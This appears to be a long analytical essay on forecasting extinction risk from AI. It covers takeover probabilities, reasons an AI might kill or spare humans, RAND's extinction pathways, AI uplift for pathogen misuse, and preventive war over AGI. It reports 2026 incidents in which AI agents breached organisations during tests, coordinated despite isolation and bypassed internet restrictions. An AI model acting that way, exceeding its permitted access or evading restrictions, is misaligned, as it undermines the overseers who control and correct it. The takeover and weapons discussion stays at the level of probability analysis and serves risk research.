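- **Alignment:** very powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If t, c, a and o are the chances that each succeeds, given that those before it have failed, then

P(doom) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

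The three philosophers work this out for several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
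| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The believer in alignment, for example, gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. For someone who gives each story between 5% and 25%, the formula puts the risk between 32% and 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower end, which looks like a slip.)

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. A forecaster who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5%. They doubt that such confidence is reasonable, because AI systems may compete with people for resources and oversight would have to keep working as the systems improve. Small risks also build up over time. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of disaster within a thousand years is 63%. A ban would be hard to sustain too, because every country gains by breaking it.

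This method resembles Carlsmith's in that both multiply a series of conditional probabilities, and both allow humanity to survive if one step goes well. They differ in which claims a cautious person hesitates to believe, so the same reluctance to sound confident lowers Carlsmith's estimate and raises this one. If she gives none of Carlsmith's six premises more than 50%, her estimate of the risk can't exceed 1.6%, whereas if she gives none of the four survival stories more than 50%, it can't fall below 6.25%.

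Adding more stages would distort this method too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how a long list of alternative routes can make an outcome look too likely. If there are ten survival stories and each is given a 20% chance after the earlier ones have failed, the chance of survival is 89%, even if nobody finds any of the ten convincing. Cappelen and his co-authors mention further possibilities, such as rival AI systems that keep each other in check, but leave readers to add them.

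Their totals also aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because they cover the next few thousand years, include the misuse of powerful AI by terrorists, and count the loss of human autonomy as doom even if people survive. A forecaster could accept their 6.25% and still give a much lower probability to a takeover by misaligned AI this century.

### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

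The figures above for Carlsmith's premises are all at least three years old. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as claims that evidence can support or undermine, and adds the precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. This matters for premise 3 because a system that knows this could behave well during testing and misbehave after deployment.

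Premise 1 has become much more likely. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates a recent doubling time of about four months on a stricter version of the measure. The trend may not last, but 2070 is 44 years away. Premise 2 also looks more likely, since companies already compete to sell agents that plan and act with little supervision.

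The most direct evidence on premise 3 is what some of those agents did in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

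These agents gained access that nobody had given them because it helped with a task, which is the behaviour Carlsmith's argument predicts. But METR thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them, which is far from seeking lasting control over people. Human mistakes in setting up the tests also explain part of what happened at Anthropic. A forecaster who thinks such incidents are three times as likely if premise 3 is true as if it is false should raise the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 67%, which would take Carlsmith's original total to 8.6%. Someone who sees the incidents mostly as failures of test design would raise it much less.

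In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic judged the risk that misaligned actions by its own model, Claude Opus 4, would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low, though not completely negligible. This is reassuring about that model but is little evidence about the risk by 2070. A model can be safe because its aims are harmless or because it isn't yet capable of much harm, and only harmless aims would count against premise 3. Anthropic also has an interest in finding its models safe, and it made this judgment before the incidents of 2026.

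Premise 4 is harder to update. The incidents so far have caused far less than a trillion dollars in damage, so they are the kind of early warning that Carlsmith expected. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. On 20 September another agent got round restrictions on its internet access, and the company announced a wider pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Carlsmith can point out that a developer stopped valuable work after fairly minor harm, but Soares can reply that the first pause didn't prevent the next incident.

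Small accidents may also change little. Cappelen and his co-authors imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts development, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They suggest that people who hope for a ban should consider how to make more political use of accidents that do happen.

The speed of detection is the most relevant evidence for premise 5. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A week's delay mattered little here, but it could matter a great deal with systems that were trying to keep control. Faster progress also leaves less time to learn from each failure before more capable systems arrive.

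A forecaster who takes all this into account might put premises 1 and 2 at 95% each and premise 3 at 50%. Her overall estimate is then 11% if she keeps Carlsmith's original figures for the other three premises, and 0.2% if she uses the superforecasters' figures. Recent events have mostly strengthened the premises that the superforecasters already found likely. The remaining gap between the two estimates depends mainly on whether people could contain a misaligned system after releasing it, and no incident has involved a system capable enough to test that.

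## From takeover to extinction

People could survive an AI takeover, so a takeover estimate is not yet an extinction estimate. To get one, a forecaster multiplies it by the probability that a takeover leaves no humans alive. It helps to split this second factor into motive and means. With T for takeover, M for motive and S for success:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(S | T and M)

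Motive here means that the AI acts in a way that would kill everyone if nothing prevented it. This includes an AI that makes the planet uninhabitable for its own purposes, even if it doesn't aim to kill anyone.

### Why an AI might kill everyone

An AI that has taken over might kill people because they might otherwise take power back, either by fighting or by building a second AI with different aims. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" This reason is strongest for an AI that has only just won, because one with overwhelming power has less to fear from survivors.

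Even an AI that doesn't see people as a threat might want the matter and energy they depend on. If it built factories and power plants as fast as it could, the waste heat might eventually boil the oceans. Or it might break down the biosphere for materials. Either would kill humans as a side effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares think human extinction is the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone than that it keeps people alive. They don't claim certainty or give a percentage. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him.

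### Why it might spare them

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research accepts much of this argument. He agrees that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would eventually kill everyone. But he thinks it probably would have a reason, because sparing people would require so little. It would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. For an AI that expects to spread through space, that delay would forfeit well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight concern for humans might be enough.

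Such a concern could be left over from training. It could also come from trade, if the AI expects to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which two parties never communicate but each acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

An AI that cared slightly about people might still not save anyone. It might be so impatient that even a month's delay seems a serious loss, or it might be racing other AIs and unable to agree with them to slow down. It might also never act on such a minor aim. Its slight concern would also do little to restrain it during the takeover, when killing billions of people might improve its chance of winning.

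Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly 70% for cases in which a slight motive exists and suffices. He then adjusts for other possibilities, such as a much stronger concern for humans, to which he gives perhaps 30%. His estimates for extinction, given a takeover, are:

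- 15% through industrial expansion.
- 4% because the AI actively wants to kill people, or to change them so much that the original people are effectively dead.
- 5% through killing during the takeover or to hold on to power, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction.

These add up to about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects an average of 35% of people to die, so the expected share of humanity killed in a takeover is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. Christiano's figures are similar. He puts the probability of AI takeover at 22%, and the probability of a takeover in which most humans die at 11%.

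Greenblatt counts only extinctions within 300 years of the takeover. He also doesn't count people as dead if they agree to have their minds copied into computers, so some of the worlds he counts as survival might contain no biological humans. An estimate of the probability that the biological species ends should therefore be somewhat higher than his 25%. Other worlds he counts as survival might have only a few people, living in shelters on a ruined Earth.

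The estimate depends mostly on how likely the AI is to care about humans at all. One reader of the notes accepted the general argument but couldn't put that probability above 10–15%. If an AI that doesn't care kills everyone, as Greenblatt believes, the reader's figure implies at least an 85% chance of extinction after a takeover. The reader argued that developers who gave an AI real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. If the training only partly worked, the AI might want a distorted version of human approval and get it from crude simulated people who praise its work.

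This is a good objection to relying on values left over from training. Because sparing people would take few resources, it's hard to be 99% sure that everyone would die, but we still don't know whether the AI would care enough to give up even those. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". He also thinks that changing one's estimate between 10% and 90% shouldn't change what people do very much, since humanity loses control of its future either way.

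### What a decisive weapon would have to achieve

An AI also needs the means, and many takeover stories involve a decisive weapon, sometimes called a wonder weapon. Defeating all opponents at once would be hard. The weapon would have to stop nuclear-armed states from retaliating, including with missiles on hidden submarines. The AI would have to develop it without anyone finding out in time to stop it, and might get only one chance to use it. The attack would also have to spare the power stations and computers the AI runs on, which rules out most ways of starting a full nuclear war.

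A decisive weapon could give its holder control of the world without killing anyone, for example by disabling every army. A forecaster therefore can't use the probability of a decisive weapon as the probability of extinction.

No weapon yet exists that could kill everyone. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports one MIT Technology Review contributor's view that today's AI capabilities offer no realistic route to killing everyone. Forecasters still include weapons that nobody has invented, because their estimates often cover decades and an AI capable of taking over would probably be very good at research. In 1937, no analyst could have pointed to a workable design for a single bomb that could destroy a city. Scientists discovered nuclear fission the next year, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb in 1945.

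People who argue from an imaginary weapon can give it whatever properties their argument needs. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the extinction arguments as "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Coxon, whose resignation helped start the public debate, admitted that he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios.

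Leaving unknown weapons out of an estimate is the same as giving them a probability of zero. A forecaster can estimate them separately. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that known means would be enough to kill everyone and, if they weren't, a 20% chance that an unknown weapon would be. Her total is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%, and anyone who distrusts the speculative part can see that it contributes 14 percentage points.

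### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The most detailed attempt to check the known means of causing extinction is the RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer led the study, working with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it using nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

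The main obstacle they found is that humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Killing the last 0.01% is a separate problem, because those people are likely to be the most isolated or the best prepared.

Of the pathways RAND's team studied, it judged nuclear war the least likely to cause extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the team thought the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. According to The Sociable's *RAND Wargames To See If AI Could Wipe Out Humanity*, the team also considered three ways AI might bring about a launch: governments could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make them, or it could take control without permission.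 The team found "no plausible way" for AI to get past existing constraints and cause extinction. Weaker safeguards would make a launch easier, but they wouldn't make extinction more likely once the weapons were fired.

A commission of experts convened by the medical journal The Lancet was more pessimistic. In October 2026, it judged that nuclear war has "extinction potential" this century and warned of famine in every region of the world (Common Dreams, *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*). Such a famine could kill billions. But humanity would go extinct only if no community anywhere found enough to eat, and RAND's argument about dispersed survivors still seems strong here.

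Vermeer's team took the other two threats more seriously. They judged that pathogens could plausibly cause extinction, but the AI would afterwards have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can produce much more powerful greenhouse gases, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise that production without international monitors stopping it.

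The original hypothesis therefore didn't fully survive. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but isn't impossible. In all three scenarios, the AI would need to:

1. have the aim of causing extinction;
2. control the physical systems that create the threat;
3. persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. keep running without humans to maintain it.

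Vermeer expects any attempt to fail if the AI lacks one of these. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that has all four, perhaps without intending to.

### What changes after a takeover

RAND considers an AI that starts in a world humans still run. We are asking what happens after humans have lost control. By then the AI has already met some of the four requirements, because it controls the important physical systems and has much less need to hide.

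Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI in permanent control could take billions of years to finish killing off humanity. It also cites past genocides, in which people who controlled a population killed much of it with simple technology. Those genocides generally left survivors, but many survived because they escaped or because the killers lost power. After a permanent worldwide takeover, survivors might have nowhere to escape to and no prospect of the AI losing power.

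The fourth requirement matters more. An AI that still needs people to mine ore and repair power lines has a strong reason to keep some of them alive. That reason would last only until robots could do the work, which might take years or decades.

The first requirement, an aim of causing extinction, doesn't apply to the side-effect route, where an AI could, for example, overheat the planet by running its own industry. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. He may be right about secret plots, but the side-effect route doesn't depend on one. RAND's study is therefore good evidence that an AI would struggle to exterminate humanity while humans are still in charge, but much weaker evidence about humanity's chances of survival once they no longer are.

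### Catastrophe and recovery

So far the argument has mostly assumed that extinction follows a huge disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate that case from existential outcomes that arrive without one. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part. Let E be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that nobody can reverse, or disempowerment. Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three, given that the catastrophe happens. Then:

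P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

The first term covers disasters from which humanity never recovers. The second mainly covers a gradual, permanent loss of control without a great disaster. Q accounts for recovery, and is higher if enough people, knowledge and working institutions survive. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimates and warn against assuming that the second term is zero.

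The same formula gives the probability of extinction alone if Q is replaced by Q_bio, the chance that some humans survive a catastrophe. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, an 80% chance that somebody survives it, and a 0.5% chance of extinction without any catastrophe, perhaps because births under AI rule slowly decline to zero. The total is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.005 = 2.5%. Raising the survival chance to 90% would cut the total to 1.5%.

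Q and Q_bio differ greatly after a takeover. If an AI rules the survivors forever, a better chance of survival raises Q_bio but not Q.

Recovery would also be harder than after a natural disaster. The dust from an asteroid strike eventually settles, but an AI in power could keep getting stronger and stop people from rebuilding. Food stores and shelters might help most after a failed takeover attempt, which Greenblatt notes could also kill a great many people.

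### Two views multiplied out

Two hypothetical forecasters show how estimates can differ. The first agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a powerful AI would almost certainly use up the Earth, and she thinks it would easily reach any survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares give no percentage, so her figures of 95% for motive and 99% for means are illustrative. The second uses Greenblatt's 25% for motive, since he largely takes the means for granted. She finds RAND's argument about dispersed survivors persuasive, so she gives the AI only a 50% chance of killing them all, also an invented figure.

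The last two columns multiply each view by two takeover estimates: the 5.4% from Carlsmith's original premises, and Christiano's 22%.

| View | Motive | Means | Extinction given takeover | Extinction, if takeover is 5.4% | Extinction, if takeover is 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is indifferent and thorough | 95% | 99% | 94% | 5.1% | 20.7% |
| AI may care slightly, and survivors are hard to reach | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

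The two forecasters differ by a factor of 7.5 even when they agree about takeover. If they also disagree about takeover, the gap can grow to a factor of about 30.

People can also disagree about both probabilities and still arrive at a similar overall risk of extinction. Someone who accepts Christiano's 22% for takeover and Greenblatt's 25% for extinction given takeover gets 5.5%. That is almost the same as the 5.1% in the first row, which assumes that takeover is unlikely but would nearly always cause extinction.

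The same arithmetic can turn an extinction estimate into a takeover estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction itself within a decade. If all of that risk came through takeover and he shared Greenblatt's 25%, he would have to put the chance of takeover within the decade above 40%. With the first forecaster's 94%, a takeover probability of about 11% would be enough.

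## Human misuse of AI to make pathogens

In this pathway, a person or small group who wants to cause mass death uses AI to make and release a pathogen. Wartime attacks and plagues started by a misaligned AI are counted elsewhere.

### The chain as a product

A forecaster can write the annual probability of extinction by this route as roughly

N × s × u × (1 − g) × k

The values below are invented, purely to illustrate the arithmetic.

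| Factor | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| N | People or groups who try in a given year | 2 |
| s | Chance that one attempt starts a large epidemic, without AI or safeguards | 0.1% |
| u | Uplift, the number of times likelier AI makes success | 5 |
| g | Chance that safeguards stop an attempt that would have succeeded | 60% |
| k | Chance that a large epidemic kills everyone | 0.1% |

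The first four factors give the annual chance of a large epidemic: 2 × 0.001 × 5 × 0.4 = 0.4%. Multiplying by a k of 0.1% gives an annual extinction risk of 4 in a million, or about 0.03% over 75 years. If k is 10% instead, with the same attackers, AI and safeguards, the 75-year risk is about 3%.

Some of these attacks would have succeeded without AI. With u = 1 and the same safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.08%, so AI accounts for four-fifths of the total. Replacing u with u − 1 gives only the risk that AI adds.

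### Who gains the most from AI

The short formula treats all attackers alike, but Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, separates them by training. He estimates the annual chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and how that chance would change if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no new safeguards. Where a cell has two figures, the second is with AI coaching.

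| | Biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would get past the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
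| Resulting chance of an attack per year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

The last row is the product of his central figures. He labels the third row as the share who would be stopped, but his totals for the AI case only follow if it is the share who get through. He gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. In his simulations, the annual risk is 0.15% without the coaching and about 1% with it.

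Without AI, about three-quarters of the attack risk comes from trained biologists, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI coaching, about 60% of the risk comes from science and engineering graduates. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, since most of the newly capable belong to groups less inclined to try. Righetti also assumes that easier success would tempt more people, so the attempt rate doubles in two of the columns, an effect that a forecaster would miss by changing only the success rate.

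Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave similar medians, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. His 90% range for the AI case is 0.15% to 13% a year. The least certain input is how many people would try, because there have been so few past attempts.

### The 2025 forecasting study

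A larger group answered a similar question without seeing anyone else's model. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised the estimate for various things that AI might turn out to be able to do. The experts' medians were:

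| Assumption | Probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase in the third row, but they are demanding. Governments would have to require leading models to be proprietary, developers would have to protect them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and companies that sell synthetic genetic material would have to screen customers and orders. The estimate is of little use for judging the risk if people can download an equally capable model and remove its restrictions.

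Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then imply that the risk for 2028 is closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

A later survey casts doubt on that reading. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, months after o3 had matched the virologists. The participants and the wording were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but people may raise their estimates more when they imagine an alarming test result than when one occurs. The survey also counts accidental releases as human-caused, so the 0.3% includes more than misuse.

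### What happened when novices tried

A model that answers questions well might still be little help in a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) judged research on AI and biological risk to be early-stage and often speculative. The best evidence since then is an eight-week randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

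They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them harmless tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the day with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

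The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift for novices from the models of mid-2025, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the steps separately, so the success rates don't show how many novices could manage a whole project alone. Righetti's estimate of today's risk also depends less on novices than on trained people.

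Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' predictions were the furthest from the true figures, at 30% and 40%. After learning those figures, most of those who answered again kept or lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, and the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found a fivefold uplift. They therefore see novices' lack of skill as only one of several things that keep the risk low.

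There is little newer evidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions and computer work, which can't show whether they could do laboratory work. No published trial appears to have tested how much the models of 2026 help with hands-on work.

For those models, forecasters have to rely largely on the developers. AI companies set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. In 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) finds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

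These findings are consistent with the trial, because someone who already has skills and equipment can spot a wrong answer and use a right one, whereas a novice often can't do either. A forecaster might therefore keep the uplift for novices near 1.4 and set a higher one for trained attackers. One reason for caution is that a company is judging its own product, although admitting that a model is dangerous is not obviously in the company's interest.

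### From catastrophe to extinction

All the estimates so far concern epidemics that kill thousands or millions of people. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one in 80,000 of the world's population. If the chance of such an epidemic were 1.5% every year, the chance of at least one within 75 years would be 68%. A forecaster could accept that figure and still give extinction a tiny probability.

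The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about larger disasters. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports these medians for genetically engineered pathogens by 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| At least 10% dies within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.01% | 1% |

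The two groups differ by a factor of about four on catastrophe (the middle row) and a factor of a hundred on extinction (the last row). Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives the implied chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about one in 80 for the superforecasters and one in three for the experts. For AI, by contrast, the groups disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen at all.

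Only seven experts answered the last two questions at the end of the tournament, so one or two people could have moved their median a long way. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and Williams thinks these experts were probably more worried than the field as a whole. Their answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert expected that no biological attack, by a state or anyone else, would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 800 million by 2100. The later deadline explains some of the difference. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected the two estimates, or that they had other routes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen.

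The figures cover engineered pathogens from every source, including states, accidents and possibly AI systems acting for themselves. A forecaster who uses them to estimate the risk from misuse alone has to exclude those cases.

### Whether misuse could kill everyone

Sceptics can accept a high risk of terrible epidemics and still put k close to zero. RAND's point about isolated survivors applies even more strongly here, because a small group of humans would find it much harder than an AI to hunt survivors down, especially if the group were dying of the same disease.

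Few people would want to cause human extinction with a pathogen. Most terrorists have a cause or a community that they hope will outlive the attack, and they can't limit a contagious disease to their chosen targets. Many tournament forecasters doubted that anyone would choose such a weapon when easier ones exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk classes attacks by rogue actors among scenarios with no obvious path to existential catastrophe, but it makes an exception for the spread of dangerous weapons technology, which is the concern here. It describes its ratings as initial intuitions.

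The case for a higher k is that past diseases are a poor guide to designed ones. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and killing every host doesn't help them spread, but a person designing a pathogen could aim to kill every host. A few small groups have wanted to destroy most or all of humanity but lacked the means. Several forecasters in the tournament also thought that making a dangerous pathogen would be easier than defending against it. Others expected medicine to keep improving, and AI could speed up that work too.

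Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the people who know most have good reason not to publish their arguments. The tournament's organizers kept its questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the team debates for fear that the written reasoning would help an attacker. Righetti likewise leaves out some of the detail behind his estimate of a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. As a result, k, the factor on which extinction estimates differ most, also has the least public evidence.

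We can at least check which values of k fit the other estimates. At Righetti's rate of about 1% a year with AI coaching, we should expect roughly 0.8 epidemics over 75 years. To get the experts' 1% chance of extinction from these attacks alone, one epidemic in 80 would have to kill everyone. That would add about 100 million to the average death toll per epidemic, but Righetti's average is only 2.5 million. To get the superforecasters' 0.01%, about one in 8,000 would have to kill everyone. That would add about a million to the average, which is much easier to reconcile with Righetti's figure.

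So a forecaster who accepts Righetti's model of lone attackers with known viruses can't get close to a 1% chance of extinction from it. She would also have to expect new pathogens far worse than the known ones, or attackers with far greater resources. Righetti's scenario in which AI or other tools also help to discover new viruses raises the average death toll to 10 million, still about a tenth of the toll that a 1% chance would require. For extinction, the developers' thresholds for novel weapons therefore matter more than the success rate of novices. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for such weapons, which is modest evidence for a low k in the near term.

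## War between AI-backed coalitions

Governments have resources that lone attackers lack, and in a war they might use pathogens, nuclear weapons and new inventions together. In this pathway, rival coalitions fight a war that humanity doesn't survive. A forecaster can write the probability as

P(extinction through war) = W × m × U × X

W is the chance of a great-power war if AI had no influence, and m is the factor by which AI changes that chance. U is the chance that such a war escalates without limit, defined here as killing more than a tenth of humanity. X is the chance that everyone then dies.

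### Striking before a rival wins the race

A government that expects a rival to build a decisive weapon may prefer to fight while it can still win. Suppose it values what is at stake at V, has a chance p of winning a war now, and expects the war to cost c. If it waits, it sees a chance r that the rival's AI will leave it helpless. It gains from attacking if

pV − c > (1 − r)V

Suppose, using invented values, that winning is worth V = 100, an attack has a p = 60% chance of success, and the war would do c = 30 in damage. Attacking is then worth 30, so the government should wait unless r, its chance of losing the race, is above 70%. If nuclear retaliation raises the damage to 90, attacking is worth −30, which is worse than certain defeat in the race, worth 0.

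The political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep war very damaging, even for a state with AGI. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI won't enable a state to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or block every missile. His reasons are that nobody could test such a plan in real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, vary its routines at random and keep critical systems off networks.

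However, leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller warns in his chapter that a government might attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on a sudden AGI breakthrough. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses.

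*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to a passage quoted by Import AI, the odds are highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. All of these beliefs raise r. The study also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This would make sense if the state's AI had already reduced what it would lose in a war.

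### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could deter each other from using AI to seek dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that overwhelm everyone else, or it might lose control of its AI. Its rivals would want to prevent both outcomes, and could do so by sabotaging its AI projects. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from seeking dominance this way.

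The sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate through open cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may happen by default. Precedents for the sabotage include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. But unlike the United States and China, neither Germany nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

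Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a response to Hendrycks and his co-authors, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", because nobody could tell when the critical moment had come (quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). If this led to a 5% chance of a mistaken strike each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 40%.

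The threat might also stop working, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could perhaps block their attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

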